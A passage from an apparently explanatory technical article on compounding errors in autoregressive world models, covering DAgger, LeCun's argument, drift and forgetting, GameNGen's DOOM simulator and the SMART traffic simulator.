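Ross and colleagues also prove a better bound, $uT\varepsilon$, which holds when $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in the situations the *program* encounters. Here $u$ is the most that a single mistake can add to the remaining cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can get the car back into its lane within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the cost grows only in proportion to $T$. If the car has gone over a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic again.

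Their algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), trains the program on situations that it encounters itself. The program first trains on the expert's demonstrations and then drives. The expert labels each situation that came up with the correct action, and the program trains again on everything collected so far. After roughly $uT$ rounds, the extra cost of the best program is at most $uT\varepsilon_N$ plus a constant, where $\varepsilon_N$ is the error of the best available program on all the situations collected. This guarantee assumes plenty of data in each round, a strongly convex loss function, and an expert who can label the situations. It also doesn't ensure that $\varepsilon_N$ is small. If no available program can handle both ordinary and unusual situations, collecting more of them won't help much.

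### When there is no expert to ask

A driver can show how to steer back from the edge of the road, but no one can supply the correct next frame after a half-dissolved door in DOOM, because the game never reaches that state. *Improving Multi-Step Prediction of Learned Time Series Models* (Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell, 2015) solved this by using the recording as the expert. The method rolls out the model from a recorded starting point and pairs each predicted state $\hat x_t$ with the recorded next state $x_{t+1}$ as its training target. The model learns to return to the recorded path after its own mistakes, and DAgger's guarantee still applies.

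The follow-up by Venkatraman, Boots and colleagues included a test on a toy slot car whose position on the track runs from 0 to 1. An ordinary method learned a linear model that multiplied errors in its most sensitive direction by 1.0122 per step, or by 38 over 300 steps. Training on corrected rollouts lowered the multiplier to 0.9986. At a horizon of 50 steps the two models were almost equally accurate, with errors of 0.0125 and 0.0120. At 300 steps the ordinary model's error was 0.54 and the other's was 0.029. On a second recording the gain was slight (0.0087 to 0.0079), and at some horizons the ordinary method did better.

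*Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2016) compares two models of a simple game in which a spaceship fires at targets, each with a small bullseye that moves back and forth. Both models predict every pixel from the current image alone, so they can't tell which way a bullseye in the centre is moving, but everything else can be predicted perfectly. The first model has the lowest possible one-step error, but when it misplaces the bullseye, it produces an image that the game would never show and makes further mistakes from there. Within a few steps whole targets vanish, and the model is useless for planning. The second model makes exactly the same mistakes when it starts from a real image, but it also gives sensible predictions from the incorrect images, so a planner can use it.

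Talvitie also proved that when the environment is deterministic and actions don't depend on the state, a model's error on its own rollouts bounds planning error more tightly than its one-step error does.

### Are long sequences doomed?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has made the best-known argument that they are. It concerns language models, but its formula could apply to any rollout. In LeCun (2024), *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, $e$ is the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers, and an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

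$$P(\text{correct}) = (1 - e)^n.$$

At $e = 1\%$, this probability halves about every 70 tokens. LeCun concluded that such models are "doomed" and that the flaw is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reported that he repeated the claim in September 2025.

The algebra of the exponential error-compounding argument is correct, but it rests on three assumptions, which Miranda (2026) lists in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*: every token carries the same risk, errors are independent, and no error is ever corrected. For world models, the assumption that errors are never corrected matters most. Suppose a rollout goes wrong with probability 0.01 per step and, once wrong, recovers with probability 0.1 per step. In the long run, it is right $0.1/(0.1 + 0.01)$, or 91%, of the time, although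 the chance of 200 steps without a single error is only 13%. The 13% is the relevant number for a mathematical proof, where every step has to hold, but someone playing a game cares more about the 91%, because a wall texture that flickers for ten frames and then settles does little harm.

The other two assumptions can be too pessimistic or too optimistic. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors cluster at a few key tokens. If only 20 tokens in a text of 1,000 carry a 1% risk and the rest carry none, the text is correct 82% of the time, compared with about once in 23,000 if all 1,000 do. This helps only as long as the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a model in which each earlier error raises the risk of the next, so that the risk at step $t$ is about $\bar q\,(1 + c)^{t-1}$. With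 illustrative values of $\bar q = 0.1\%$ and $c = 0.02$, the risk at step 200 is 5%, so assuming independence is too optimistic. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) says the outcome depends on how far an error reaches. An error in code tends to affect only nearby lines, while one early in a poem can spoil the whole poem.

A commenter on the forum post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* gave a better version of LeCun's argument. They argued that a long enough sample takes a model far outside its training data, where it has seen no examples of correct behaviour. This problem is called exposure bias, and it can occur without a fixed error rate. A possible remedy is to provide the missing examples, as DAgger does, so it doesn't follow that the problem is "not fixable".

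Errors can also compound in LeCun's proposal, since his slides show a rollout in which one world model is applied at several time steps in a row to predict the results of planned actions. The design limits this somewhat by predicting abstract descriptions instead of pixels and by making long-range predictions at a coarser level, which takes fewer steps. The slides also equate the method with model predictive control, in which a planner usually starts again from a fresh observation after each action.

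A researcher's blog post, *On "Error Accumulation" in Causal AR World Models*, gives two reasons why errors compound less in language models than in video models. A language model always outputs a valid token, so a small disturbance inside the network often doesn't change the text, whereas a video model passes on every slight error in brightness or shape. Language models' training text is also vast enough to include plenty of bad and strange writing, so they have been trained to continue it.

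Some failures that look like compounding errors have a different cause. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) describes a path-finding task in which teacher forcing itself causes the failure. During training, the model always sees the correct path so far, so it learns to continue a path but never learns to choose the right first step. It then fails immediately, on short paths as well as long ones, and correcting errors as they arise can't fix the problem. The visual inertia that Zhu and colleagues found in *Astra* seems related.

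### Drift, divergence and forgetting

A rollout can go wrong in three ways that people often lump together. In *drift*, the picture decays. A door blurs or colours turn garish, and anyone can see the damage without knowing what should have happened. In *trajectory divergence*, the picture stays realistic but departs from what the real environment would have done. For example, the player may be three steps further down a corridor than in the recorded game. In *forgetting*, the rollout contradicts its own past. The player turns away from a red door and turns back to find a blue one, though each frame looks good.

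Forgetting doesn't require compounding at all. A model whose one-step predictions were as good as its context allows would still forget whatever had left that context. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Error Analyses of Auto-Regressive Video Diffusion Models*, make the separation mathematical. They measure error by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and split it into four sources:

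- the random noise at the start differs slightly from real video at full noise
- the network's estimate of the denoising direction is imperfect
- the program takes a limited number of denoising steps
- the model sees only part of the past, which they call the *memory bottleneck*

The memory bottleneck at step $k$ is the conditional mutual information

$$I(\text{Output}_k;\ \text{Past}_k \mid \text{Input}_k),$$

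the amount that the unseen past would still reveal about the next frames to someone who already had the model's input. Their example comes from Oasis, a playable imitation of Minecraft. The player looks up until only sky fills the screen, then looks down again at a completely different landscape. The sky frames contain almost nothing about the ground, so the quantity is large. It would be zero if the input summed up everything relevant in the past.

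They also prove that this error is unavoidable when the learner sees examples of past and input together, and of input and output together, but never all three at once. If the mutual information can be as large as $s$, then for any learning method there is a case in which the KL divergence is at least $s^2/2$ with probability at least one half, however much data the learner has. The proof doesn't apply to a model that sees the relevant past, and giving a model more of the past lowers the bound.

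Tests in DMLab, a three-dimensional maze game, fit the theory. With 16 past frames as memory, the best design recalled features such as wall colour in 52% of cases when they were within the last 16 frames, 3% when they were 16 to 48 frames back, and 0% beyond that. With 112 frames of memory, the rates for the same three ranges were 48%, 28% and 23%.

For the three other sources, Wang and colleagues show that the error of the $K$-th short clip in a rollout is at most a starting error plus $K$ times a fixed error per step. This bound grows linearly rather than exponentially because it uses the KL divergence between two distributions, whereas the recursion tracks the distance between two particular states, which can keep growing. KL divergence can't increase when both distributions go through the same generation step, so each step adds only its own contribution. Error also grew in practice in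 four video systems, where the FVD of 16-frame clips got steadily worse later in the video.

Reducing a model's forgetting can make its errors build up faster. Among several versions of one model that compressed past frames to different degrees, those that remembered more also lost image quality faster. One proposed explanation is that a model that extracts more information from past frames also extracts more of their flaws. The comparison covers only those few versions, but the explanation makes sense because the frames a model generates contain errors.

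### What common scores miss

The easiest way to score a world model is to give it recorded history and compare its prediction of the next frame with the recorded one. This hides all three failures. Drift can't build up, because the test replaces the model's output with the recorded frame after every step. The same reset puts the player back in the right place before any divergence can grow. Forgetting rarely causes an error, because the last few frames are nearly always enough to predict the next one. In the door example, this test finds two mistakes, while the rollout has 76. Talvitie's two spaceship models would get the same score.

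So the test has to use the model's own rollouts, but a frame-by-frame comparison with a recording then penalizes harmless divergence, as it does with GameNGen. Talvitie illustrates the problem with an environment that flips a fair coin once and leaves it as it fell. A perfect model does the same. Half the time, the two coins land differently, and the comparison counts every later prediction as wrong although the model has made no mistake.

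In the earlier example, a monster stands behind a door with probability 0.2. A perfect model draws the monster 20% of the time, so it disagrees with a recording 32% of the time. A model that always draws a ghostly monster at 20% opacity scores about three decibels higher on PSNR, because its expected squared error is 0.16 instead of 0.32, even though its picture could never occur in the game.

Some divergence is harmful. If a player presses "forward" against a closed door and the model lets the player walk through, the frames may look fine, but a planner that relies on them will learn something false. A frame-by-frame score doesn't distinguish this error from a harmless random difference, such as a monster standing elsewhere. The score is more informative in a deterministic simulator, provided the opening frames contain everything that affects what follows.

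### Is compounding error "inherently irreducible"?

A 2025 paper on interactive Minecraft video makes the boldest claim in this literature. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *VRAG*, write in their abstract that they "reveal that compounding error is inherently irreducible in autoregressive video generation". (They are a different group from the Chen and colleagues behind Diffusion Forcing.)

In one experiment, researchers trained several models on 17 hours of Minecraft play, then had each generate 20 videos of up to 1,200 frames, one frame at a time, from random action sequences. They compared each frame with the true video using SSIM, a similarity score that equals 1 for identical images. A baseline with a context of 10 frames averaged 0.297, and one with 20 frames averaged 0.321. Their own system, which retrieves relevant earlier frames and also receives the player's position, averaged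 0.349.

All of these scores are low and fall over time, but no theorem connects that to irreducibility. According to its attached checklist, the paper contains no theoretical results. The introduction is worded more cautiously than the abstract and describes the problem as possibly inherent to current methods. The researchers also reduced the error, so "irreducible" can only mean that some error always remains.

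The choice of score weakens the case further. A player who walks for 1,200 frames enters land that the opening frames never showed. Even a perfect model would have to invent that land, and would get a low SSIM because it wouldn't match the true video. The researchers describe much the same problem in their appendix. In one video, frame 270 looked far better than frame 1,080, yet SSIM, PSNR and LPIPS rated the two about equally because both already differed so much from the true video. The researchers also trained a network to tell real frames from generated ones, and its scores did reflect the decline in quality. They left it out of the main results because it didn't transfer well to other models and datasets.

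Some error always enters a rollout because no learned model has $\varepsilon = 0$, and a long rollout in an unpredictable world will depart from any one recording. Neither fact implies that errors must keep growing. In the recursion, a model with $L = 0.9$ has a permanent error that never exceeds 0.1. Wang and colleagues don't prove that errors must grow either, since they give only an upper bound on accumulated error and leave a lower bound to future work.

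There are also signs that errors grow more slowly at larger scale. *On "Error Accumulation" in Causal AR World Models* reports that the largest commercial models extend videos quite robustly, and that developers on one leading world model had barely paid attention to the issue. It also reports that, during work on a video model called FramePack, there was less decay when the prompt described something common in the training data, such as a walk through a city. This evidence is anecdotal, but it is what we would expect from exposure bias, because when the training data is broader, fewer of a model's own frames differ from what it was trained on.

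### Which errors do one-shot models escape?

Within a single clip, a one-shot model never uses its own finished frames as input for later ones, so it has no exposure bias from frame to frame. It also has no memory bottleneck, because attention connects the last frame directly to the first. The other three sources of error that Wang and colleagues identify remain.

A one-shot model also has a feedback loop, during denoising. The network is trained on real clips with noise added, but when generating it receives a partly denoised clip that it produced itself. *On "Error Accumulation" in Causal AR World Models* points out that this is the same mismatch, only less visible. Longer clips don't lengthen this loop, because the number of denoising steps stays the same.

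Errors can also grow over a clip when a model denoises all its frames together. In tests by Kang and colleagues, one such model sometimes gave a ball the wrong speed. The ball then got further from its true position with every frame, even though the model did not use any frame as input for another. A widening gap between prediction and truth therefore does not by itself show that a model is compounding its own errors.

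Once a program extends the clip, errors can compound again, and the model has the same short memory as in a step-by-step rollout. They have fewer chances to feed back than in such a rollout, however, because the model in the Wan example reuses its own output only once every 76 frames.

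## How does GameNGen keep a game of DOOM playable for minutes?

GameNGen generates 20 frames a second and uses each one as input for the next, so five minutes of play is a rollout of 6,000 steps. Its network trained only on recorded play, which normally makes errors compound. The game stays playable mainly because Valevski and colleagues added random noise to the recorded frames during training, so the network learned to correct errors in earlier frames instead of copying them. It also helps that DOOM displays much of its state on the screen.

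### Collecting the footage

Valevski and colleagues wanted to simulate the game for human players but couldn't collect enough human play, so they trained an agent to play instead. It learned using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, in ViZDoom, a version of DOOM for researchers. The agent received the screen and the in-game map at low resolution, along with its last 32 actions, and played for 10 million steps.

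The agent's reward was the only part of the method specific to DOOM. The agent gained 1,000 points for a kill, 300 for hitting an enemy and 500 for finding a secret room, and lost 5,000 for dying. It also gained points for reaching new areas, with more for those further away. The reward was meant to produce varied footage that looked roughly like human play, rather than a high score. For the same reason, the agent held each action for four frames and tended to repeat its previous action, which made its movements smoother. The researchers kept recordings from throughout the agent's training, so the footage includes bad play as well as good.

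The paper reports a total of 900 million frames, although its comparison of dataset sizes treats 70 million examples as the full set. Either way, the video model processed about 90 million examples in training (700,000 steps with 128 examples each). A model trained on only one million examples could draw unfamiliar viewpoints well, but it didn't reproduce the game's rules well enough for players to kill monsters.

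The researchers also tested whether they needed a trained agent to generate the training data, by training a second model on footage of random key presses. Both models then continued recordings of human play. On the first generated frame they were nearly equal, with a PSNR of 25.06 for the model trained on the agent's data and 24.42 for the one trained on random play. After three seconds of rollout, the scores were 19.02 and 16.84. The gap was under one decibel close to the starting point of the level and 3.7 decibels at medium distances, presumably because random play seldom gets that far.

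### Turning an image generator into a game engine

Stable Diffusion 1.4 generates an image from a text prompt. Valevski and colleagues replaced the prompt with the player's actions. Each key press becomes one learned token, which enters the network through the attention layers that previously handled the prompt.

GameNGen pads each game frame from 320 by 240 pixels to 320 by 256 and encodes it as a latent frame of 40 by 32 positions, with four numbers at each. It stacks the last 64 latent frames behind the noisy one that the network is about to clean, so the network receives 4 + 64 × 4 = 260 numbers at every position.

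Let $x_k$ be the recorded latent frame that the model should predict and $\epsilon$ random noise of the same size. The mixture at noise level $\tau$ and the network's target are

$$x_k^{(\tau)} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_\tau}\,x_k + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_\tau}\,\epsilon, \qquad v = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_\tau}\,\epsilon - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_\tau}\,x_k,$$

where $\bar\alpha_\tau$ falls from about 1 to about 0 as the noise increases. Training minimizes the squared difference between $v$ and the network's estimate of it, given the mixture, the noise level, the past frames and the actions. The target looks odd, but it contains everything needed to recover the picture, because $x_k = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_\tau}\,x_k^{(\tau)} - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_\tau}\,v$.

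Stable Diffusion's autoencoder garbles small details, most visibly the numbers in the status bar at the bottom of the screen. Valevski and colleagues fixed this by retraining only the decoder, separately from the rest of the model, to match the pixels of recorded frames. Decoder errors, such as a smudged digit, can't cause drift because the program feeds back latent frames and never the decoded pixels.

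### From key press to screen

Suppose the player presses "fire". The program then does the following:

1. It adds "fire" to the list of the last 64 actions and drops the oldest.
2. It fills a new latent frame with random noise and stacks the last 64 latent frames behind it.
3. It runs the denoising network four times, at 10 milliseconds each.
4. It decodes the result into pixels, which takes another 10 milliseconds, and shows the flash of the gun.
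5. It stores the new latent frame as the latest piece of history and drops the oldest.

GameNGen generates a frame every 50 milliseconds, or 20 frames a second, on a single TPU, Google's AI chip. The player can press another key before GameNGen starts the next one.

GameNGen can generate frames fast enough only because it needs just four denoising steps, whereas Wan takes about 50. Valevski and colleagues saw no loss of quality compared with 20 steps or more. They suggest this is because DOOM's images are rather alike and the previous frames almost determine the next one. One step was too few. Training a one-step copy of the model, a form of distillation, recovered much of the lost quality and allowed 50 frames a second, but the images were still slightly worse, so the researchers kept the four-step version.

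More chips could raise the frame rate by working on several frames in parallel, but they wouldn't shorten the delay between a key press and its effect. The team tried using four chips to generate four candidates for each frame, hoping to filter out rare mistakes before they entered the history. Averaging the candidates gave slightly worse results than a single sample, and choosing the one closest to the median was barely better.

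### How noise teaches the network to correct errors

For each training example, the program draws a random noise level $s$ between 0 and 0.7 and adds that much Gaussian noise to the latent context frames, leaving the target frame as recorded. It also sorts $s$ into one of ten buckets and gives the network a learned vector for that bucket, which indicates roughly how noisy the context frames are.

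In the closed door example, the context frames are now noisy, but the target frame is clean. A network that copied the latest frame would copy its noise too and score badly. To do better, it has to infer the clean image. It can do this by averaging the 64 context frames, which reduces the noise to an eighth of that in a single frame if the noise in each is independent and nothing moves. It can also learn what doors in DOOM look like.

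Averaging across frames helps little in a rollout, because a blurred edge that the model drew itself persists from frame to frame. But a network that has learned to draw sharp doors from poor pictures of doors can also sharpen a door that it blurred itself. In the error recursion, the training pushes $L$ below 1 for this kind of damage.

The bucket matters because the right amount of correction depends on how noisy the history is. A faint speck is probably noise in a very noisy history but may be a distant fireball in a clean one. During play, the program can add noise to the history and report its level to the network, but Valevski and colleagues found that training with noise greatly improved results even when none was added during play. This is likely because the lowest bucket covers a range of small noise levels, so even there the network learned not to copy every detail.

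An experiment with edited frames shows the correction. The researchers changed a frame in a graphics program, filled the whole history with copies of it and let the model continue. The model ignored small local changes, which they attribute to the noise training, but larger changes persisted. A monster pasted from an advanced level into an early one often moved about, shot at the player and caused damage.

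The training is still teacher forcing, because the network never receives its own frames as input during training. Later papers describe the method in conflicting ways. *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) puts GameNGen among models that learn from clean recorded frames, which overlooks the noise added to those frames. Liu and colleagues list it among users of Diffusion Forcing, but GameNGen's network learns to denoise only the next frame, not the noisy past frames.

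### What happens without the noise

To test the method, Valevski and colleagues trained one model with noise on the context and one without, for 200,000 steps each. Both generated 64 frames from each of 512 held-out starting points, following the recorded key presses. Without the noise, quality fell quickly after 10 to 20 frames, within a second of play. In a separate example where the player stands still, the picture broke down after 20 to 30 frames in the model trained without noise but stayed intact in the model trained with it.

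This is strong evidence that the noise prevents an early collapse, but it covers only 3.2 seconds. The case for stability over minutes therefore depends on the recorded play sessions and a test with human raters.

It is also unclear how far the result carries over to other models. In *WoVR* (2026), a world model for training robots, removing the noise on context frames made long rollouts worse. But *Clean Forcing* (2026) found that context noise increased drift in a pretrained video model. According to *Recast the Past* (2026), video drifts if too little noise is added to the history during generation, and becomes static if too much is added, because the noise hides how things were moving. GameNGen may have had an easier task than general video models because it only has to model clean frames of DOOM, which cover a small range.

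### How close is the simulation to the game?

Valevski and colleagues tested the model on recorded history, on its own rollouts and on human raters.

| Test | History the model received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Next frame, 2,048 held-out sequences | recorded | PSNR 29.43, LPIPS 0.249 |
| Next frame, 2,048 sequences of human play | recorded | PSNR 25.06 |
| Frame after 3 seconds, human play | its own frames | PSNR 19.02 |
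| 16-frame clips (0.8 seconds), 512 sequences | its own frames | FVD 114 |
| 32-frame clips (1.6 seconds), 512 sequences | its own frames | FVD 186 |
| Raters pick the real game, 1.6-second clips | its own frames | 58% |
| Raters pick the real game, 3.2-second clips | its own frames | 60% |
| Raters pick the real game, after 5 to 10 minutes of play | its own frames | 50% |

GameNGen's PSNR of 29.43 is similar to that of a heavily compressed JPEG image. This is the number people usually quote, but it is a poor measure of playability because the model was predicting from recorded frames. The score on human play is also 4.4 decibels lower. People go to places and do things that the agent didn't, which the researchers count among the model's main limitations.

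Ten raters compared 130 short clips of the simulation side by side with the real game and tried to identify the real one. They did only a little better than the 50% expected from guessing. The result after 5 to 10 minutes is more impressive, because by then the model had been running on its own output for thousands of frames. If the picture had slowly decayed, the raters should have noticed.

But the raters only watched short clips of the game. Someone who sees a few seconds of a corridor can't know whether it was there a minute earlier, or whether the player pressed "left" when the view turned right. The researchers, who knew the system's weaknesses, said they could often tell the simulation from the game within seconds. The ratings are therefore good evidence against visible drift, but weak evidence about whether the game's rules and layout hold.

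### The screen as memory

The model's history covers 64 frames, or 3.2 seconds, yet a player's ammunition count can stay correct for minutes because DOOM displays it in the status bar. If the latest frame shows 50 bullets and the player fires, the network has to draw 49. It doesn't need a record of the shots fired ten minutes ago, because the latest frame already shows the total. Health and the list of available weapons carry over in the same way.

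The model has to infer other facts from the picture. Valevski and colleagues think it infers the player's location from the view, and whether the enemies in an area are already dead from the ammunition and health counts. Low ammunition suggests there has been a fight.

Extending the history beyond four frames hardly improved the scores. In models trained for 200,000 steps, going from one past frame to two raised PSNR from 20.94 to 22.03, but going from 4 to 64 added only 0.1. *MultiGen* reports similarly shrinking gains in its own DOOM model, which improved by 1.9 decibels from 2 to 4 frames and 0.5 from 4 to 32. Memory may still matter in DOOM, since forgetting rarely lowers next-frame scores. Valevski and colleagues conclude that a model would need a different architecture to make good use of a longer history.

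GameNGen can lose any information that the game doesn't display, such as a wounded monster's health once the fight has left the model's history. Li, Meng and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Pixels to States* that a model whose only state is a window of recent frames learns a game's rules as correlations between pixels, so it is hard to guarantee that the model will follow them.

If the player keeps shooting at nothing, GameNGen may mistakenly generate an enemy. The agent usually fired when an enemy was present, so the model learned to associate shooting with monsters, as in the earlier example of a one-shot model. The noise may make this worse because it is added to the past frames but not to the key presses. When noise makes a monster hard to see, repeated firing is the clearest sign that one is there.

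Footage of random key presses wouldn't have this problem, since random presses don't depend on what is on the screen, but it covers much less of the game, as the comparison between the two datasets showed. Mixing the two datasets seems worth trying, though Valevski and colleagues don't report doing so.

In *FANE* (November 2026), Zhao, Wu and Xia trained several video models on DOOM and counted rule violations in 30-second rollouts, such as ammunition that falls without a shot, health that rises without a pickup, or a dead enemy that comes back. The model most like GameNGen had all its weights retrained on frames and actions and kept no separate game state. It broke the rules 17 times a minute on familiar maps and 24 times a minute on new ones. GameNGen was not in the test, and it trained for far longer than these models, so its rate may be lower. The test does show that in models of this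 general design, a counter on the screen can look right in every frame and still not match what the player has done.

### What later simulators have surpassed

The most direct remedy is to store the state outside the picture. *MultiGen* keeps a map of the level and the player's position, and uses them to compute the distance to the walls in each direction. On generated maps, it performed about as well as GameNGen over the first 128 frames (PSNR 20.1 for *MultiGen* and 20.2 for GameNGen). Over the next 128, *MultiGen* scored higher, 18.6 to 17.3, because GameNGen had begun to generate a layout that didn't match the map. Several players can also share the map and see each other in the right places, at about 20 frames a second with one graphics processor per player. Textures and small objects are not on the map, so they can still change when a player returns to an area.

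Zhao and colleagues train a second network that tracks health, ammunition, monsters and positions as explicit numbers. The network predicts how these change with each action, and a video model draws the result. Their system, FANE, broke the rules about twice a minute on new maps. But it generates only 0.35 frames a second, so a 30-second clip takes 25 minutes and it isn't playable yet.

*Matrix-Game 4.0* (2026) avoids the problem of learned rules by keeping the rules in ordinary game code. The code produces a crude version of each scene, and the network adds materials, lighting and smoke. This gives up part of what made GameNGen interesting, which was that its network ran the whole game.

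Later systems have also passed GameNGen on speed and resolution. *Matrix-Game 3.0* (2026) reaches up to 40 frames a second at 720p, with 12 times as many pixels per frame as GameNGen, and its memory lasts about a minute. GameNGen can't easily make new games either. The same method worked for Chrome Dino, a simple jumping game, but the team had to record that game and train a separate model on it. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025), introduced a year after GameNGen, creates a playable world from a text prompt. Its successor, *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026), announced in October 2026, also generates sound.

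## How does SMART simulate traffic one motion token at a time?

*SMART* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) is a rollout model that simulates the traffic around a self-driving car without generating pixels. For each half second of traffic, it picks a short movement for every car, cyclist and pedestrian in the scene, moves them all, and uses their new positions as input for the next choice. Replaying recorded traffic isn't enough because recorded cars can't respond when the self-driving car does something new, according to *Sim Agents*, Waymo's rules for the main benchmark for such simulators. The benchmark's scenes last eight seconds, or 16 of SMART's steps.

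### A vocabulary of movements

Wu and colleagues cut the recorded paths of road users into half-second snippets. A clustering algorithm called k-disks then picked a set of snippets, the motion tokens, that covers the range of movements in the data. One token might be "four metres straight ahead" and another "three metres ahead, turning slightly left". Cars, cyclists and pedestrians each have their own vocabulary, which contains 1,024 tokens in the 7-million-parameter model and 2,048 in the largest model, which has 101 million parameters. The approach follows *Trajeglish*, in which Philion, Peng and Fidler used a small vocabulary to record paths with centimetre-level precision.

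SMART also turns the map into tokens by cutting every lane into pieces of up to five metres and matching each piece to one of 1,024 standard shapes. During training, part of the network predicts the next piece of road from the previous ones, which teaches it how lanes connect.

Every motion token is a movement that a real road user made, so SMART can't generate an unrealistic individual movement, whereas a video model can generate a blurred door. SMART can still combine plausible movements into a path that ends on the pavement. *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models* (Zhang, Karkus and colleagues, 2024) says the fixed set of tokens makes such models more stable in rollouts than models that output coordinates directly. SMART also stores positions as explicit numbers, so a cyclist hidden behind a truck stays in the simulation, while GameNGen can lose a monster behind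 a door.

### One step of the simulation

To choose a car's next token, the network gathers information through three kinds of attention:

- over time, from the car's own earlier tokens
- to the map, from road tokens within 50 metres
- between agents, from other road users within 50 metres at the same moment

All distances and angles are relative to the car, so the network receives the same input for a junction wherever it lies on the map. The 7-million-parameter model has six layers of each kind and assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. Training raises the probability of the token that matches the recording, as in a language model.

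During simulation, SMART draws at random from the five most likely tokens. Wu and colleagues found that always choosing the most likely token gives little variety, while sampling more freely can compound errors and produce unrealistic motion. Zhang and colleagues later got better benchmark scores by drawing from the 40 to 48 most likely tokens, probably because the benchmark rewards covering both unusual and typical behaviour.

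SMART chooses the tokens of all $N$ road users at the same time and independently of one another:

$$p(c_t^1, \dots, c_t^N \mid h_t, \mathcal{M}) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(c_t^i \mid h_t, \mathcal{M}),$$

where $c_t^i$ is the token of road user $i$ at step $t$, $h_t$ is everyone's history and $\mathcal{M}$ is the map. Suppose two cars wait at a junction and each sets off with probability 0.5. Both set off together 25% of the time, because neither choice can depend on the other. Half a second later, each car's input includes the other's movement, and one of them can brake. A model that generates all the paths jointly could decide from the start which car goes first.

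### Following one car

Before training, the program has to translate each recorded path into tokens, and no token fits exactly. Suppose a car drives straight ahead at 4.7 metres per half second, and each token moves it a whole number of metres (the real vocabulary is much finer). If the program matched each half second separately, it would choose "5 metres" every time. After 16 steps, the tokens would put the car at 80 metres instead of 75.2, an error of about one car length.

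SMART avoids this with *rolling matching*, which chooses each token starting from the position the previous tokens reached instead of the car's true position.

| Time | True position | Distance still to cover | Token chosen | Matched position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 4.7 m | 4.7 m | 5 m | 5.0 m |
| 1.0 s | 9.4 m | 4.4 m | 4 m | 9.0 m |
| 1.5 s | 14.1 m | 5.1 m | 5 m | 14.0 m |
| 2.0 s | 18.8 m | 4.8 m | 5 m | 19.0 m |

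The error now never exceeds half a metre, because each choice makes up for the rounding in the last one.

This keeps the training data accurate but doesn't prepare the model for its own mistakes, so Wu and colleagues add noise by sometimes replacing the best token with another of the closest few. In the example, choosing "6 metres" at the second step would put the car at 11.0 metres instead of 9.0. The true position at 1.5 seconds is 14.1 metres, so the best next token would then be "3 metres". A model trained on such sequences should learn to slow down after going too far.

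Zhang and colleagues point out that SMART trains on a *noised* next token, which in their version of the setup is drawn from the five closest tokens. After the overshoot, the target could be anything from 1 to 5 metres. These targets are right on average, but they train the model to spread its probability over several moves even when one is clearly best. GameNGen, by contrast, adds noise only to the history and keeps the target frame clean.

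### Does the noise help?

The original experiments don't clearly show whether the noise helps. Wu and colleagues compared six versions of SMART with different components. They write that M4 includes the noise and has better interaction and map scores as a result. But M4 scored lower on every measure than M3, which has one component fewer. M3 did score higher than M2, so they may have named the wrong version.

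In a cleaner test, Zhang and colleagues took one trained SMART model, which scored 0.7581 for realism on a sample of benchmark scenes, and trained it further in several ways. Ordinary training on recorded history raised the score to 0.7590, while training with SMART's noise lowered it to 0.7556. Drawing the noise from the 32 closest tokens instead of the closest five lowered it to 0.7314. They argue that the noise doesn't depend on what the model would do, so it covers many situations the model never gets into and misses some that the model does get into. However, they accept that the noise helped when Wu and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on another.

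GameNGen's noise may have worked better because it taught the network to correct errors such as blur, and SMART's tokens already rule out most errors of that kind. A car 30 centimetres further left than in the recording is usually still in a good position, so the simulator doesn't need to move it back.

Adding road tokens slightly lowered all scores when the model trained and was tested on Waymo's data. But when it trained on a different dataset, NuPlan, adding them raised its map score on Waymo's scenes from 0.603 to 0.724. Wu and colleagues suspect that the standard shapes lose some fine detail of the road, which may be why they transfer well to other data. They saw the same trade-off when they replaced k-disks with a neural network that learned the tokens. The learned tokens gave more accurate motion on familiar data but much worse interaction scores on the unfamiliar dataset, 0.687 compared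 with 0.785.

### How Waymo scores a simulator

The self-driving car company Waymo runs the Sim Agents benchmark on its own recordings. A simulator receives a map and one second of history, then generates 32 possible eight-second futures. Each scene has up to 128 road users.

Only one future happened, so the benchmark measures the probability the simulator gave it. For each road user and moment, it sorts the 32 simulated values of a quantity such as speed into a histogram and looks up the recorded value. If the real car was doing 9 metres per second and 8 of the 32 simulated speeds fall into the same bin, the recorded speed has a probability of about 0.25. A single rollout can therefore differ from the recording without penalty as long as enough of the others resemble the recording, which avoids much of the problem with frame-by-frame scores.

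The final score is a weighted average of such results. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Pei, Shi and Shen, 2025) lists the weights for the 2025 version. Collisions and driving off the road count for 25% each. The rest is divided among speed, acceleration, turning, distances to other road users and the road edge, time to collision, and running red lights. Even a perfect simulator would score below 1, because its simulated futures would be spread over everything the drivers might have done.

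### The closed-loop rule

A simulator could get a good score by generating eight seconds of movement for everyone in one go, but Waymo's 2024 rules exclude this. Each entry must call its model repeatedly, at least once per simulated second, and each call must take account of what has happened so far. The rules also separate the self-driving car from the rest of the world:

$$p(S^{\text{car}}_{1:T}, S^{\text{world}}_{1:T} \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(S^{\text{car}}_t \mid S_{<t}, c)\; p(S^{\text{world}}_t \mid S_{<t}, c),$$

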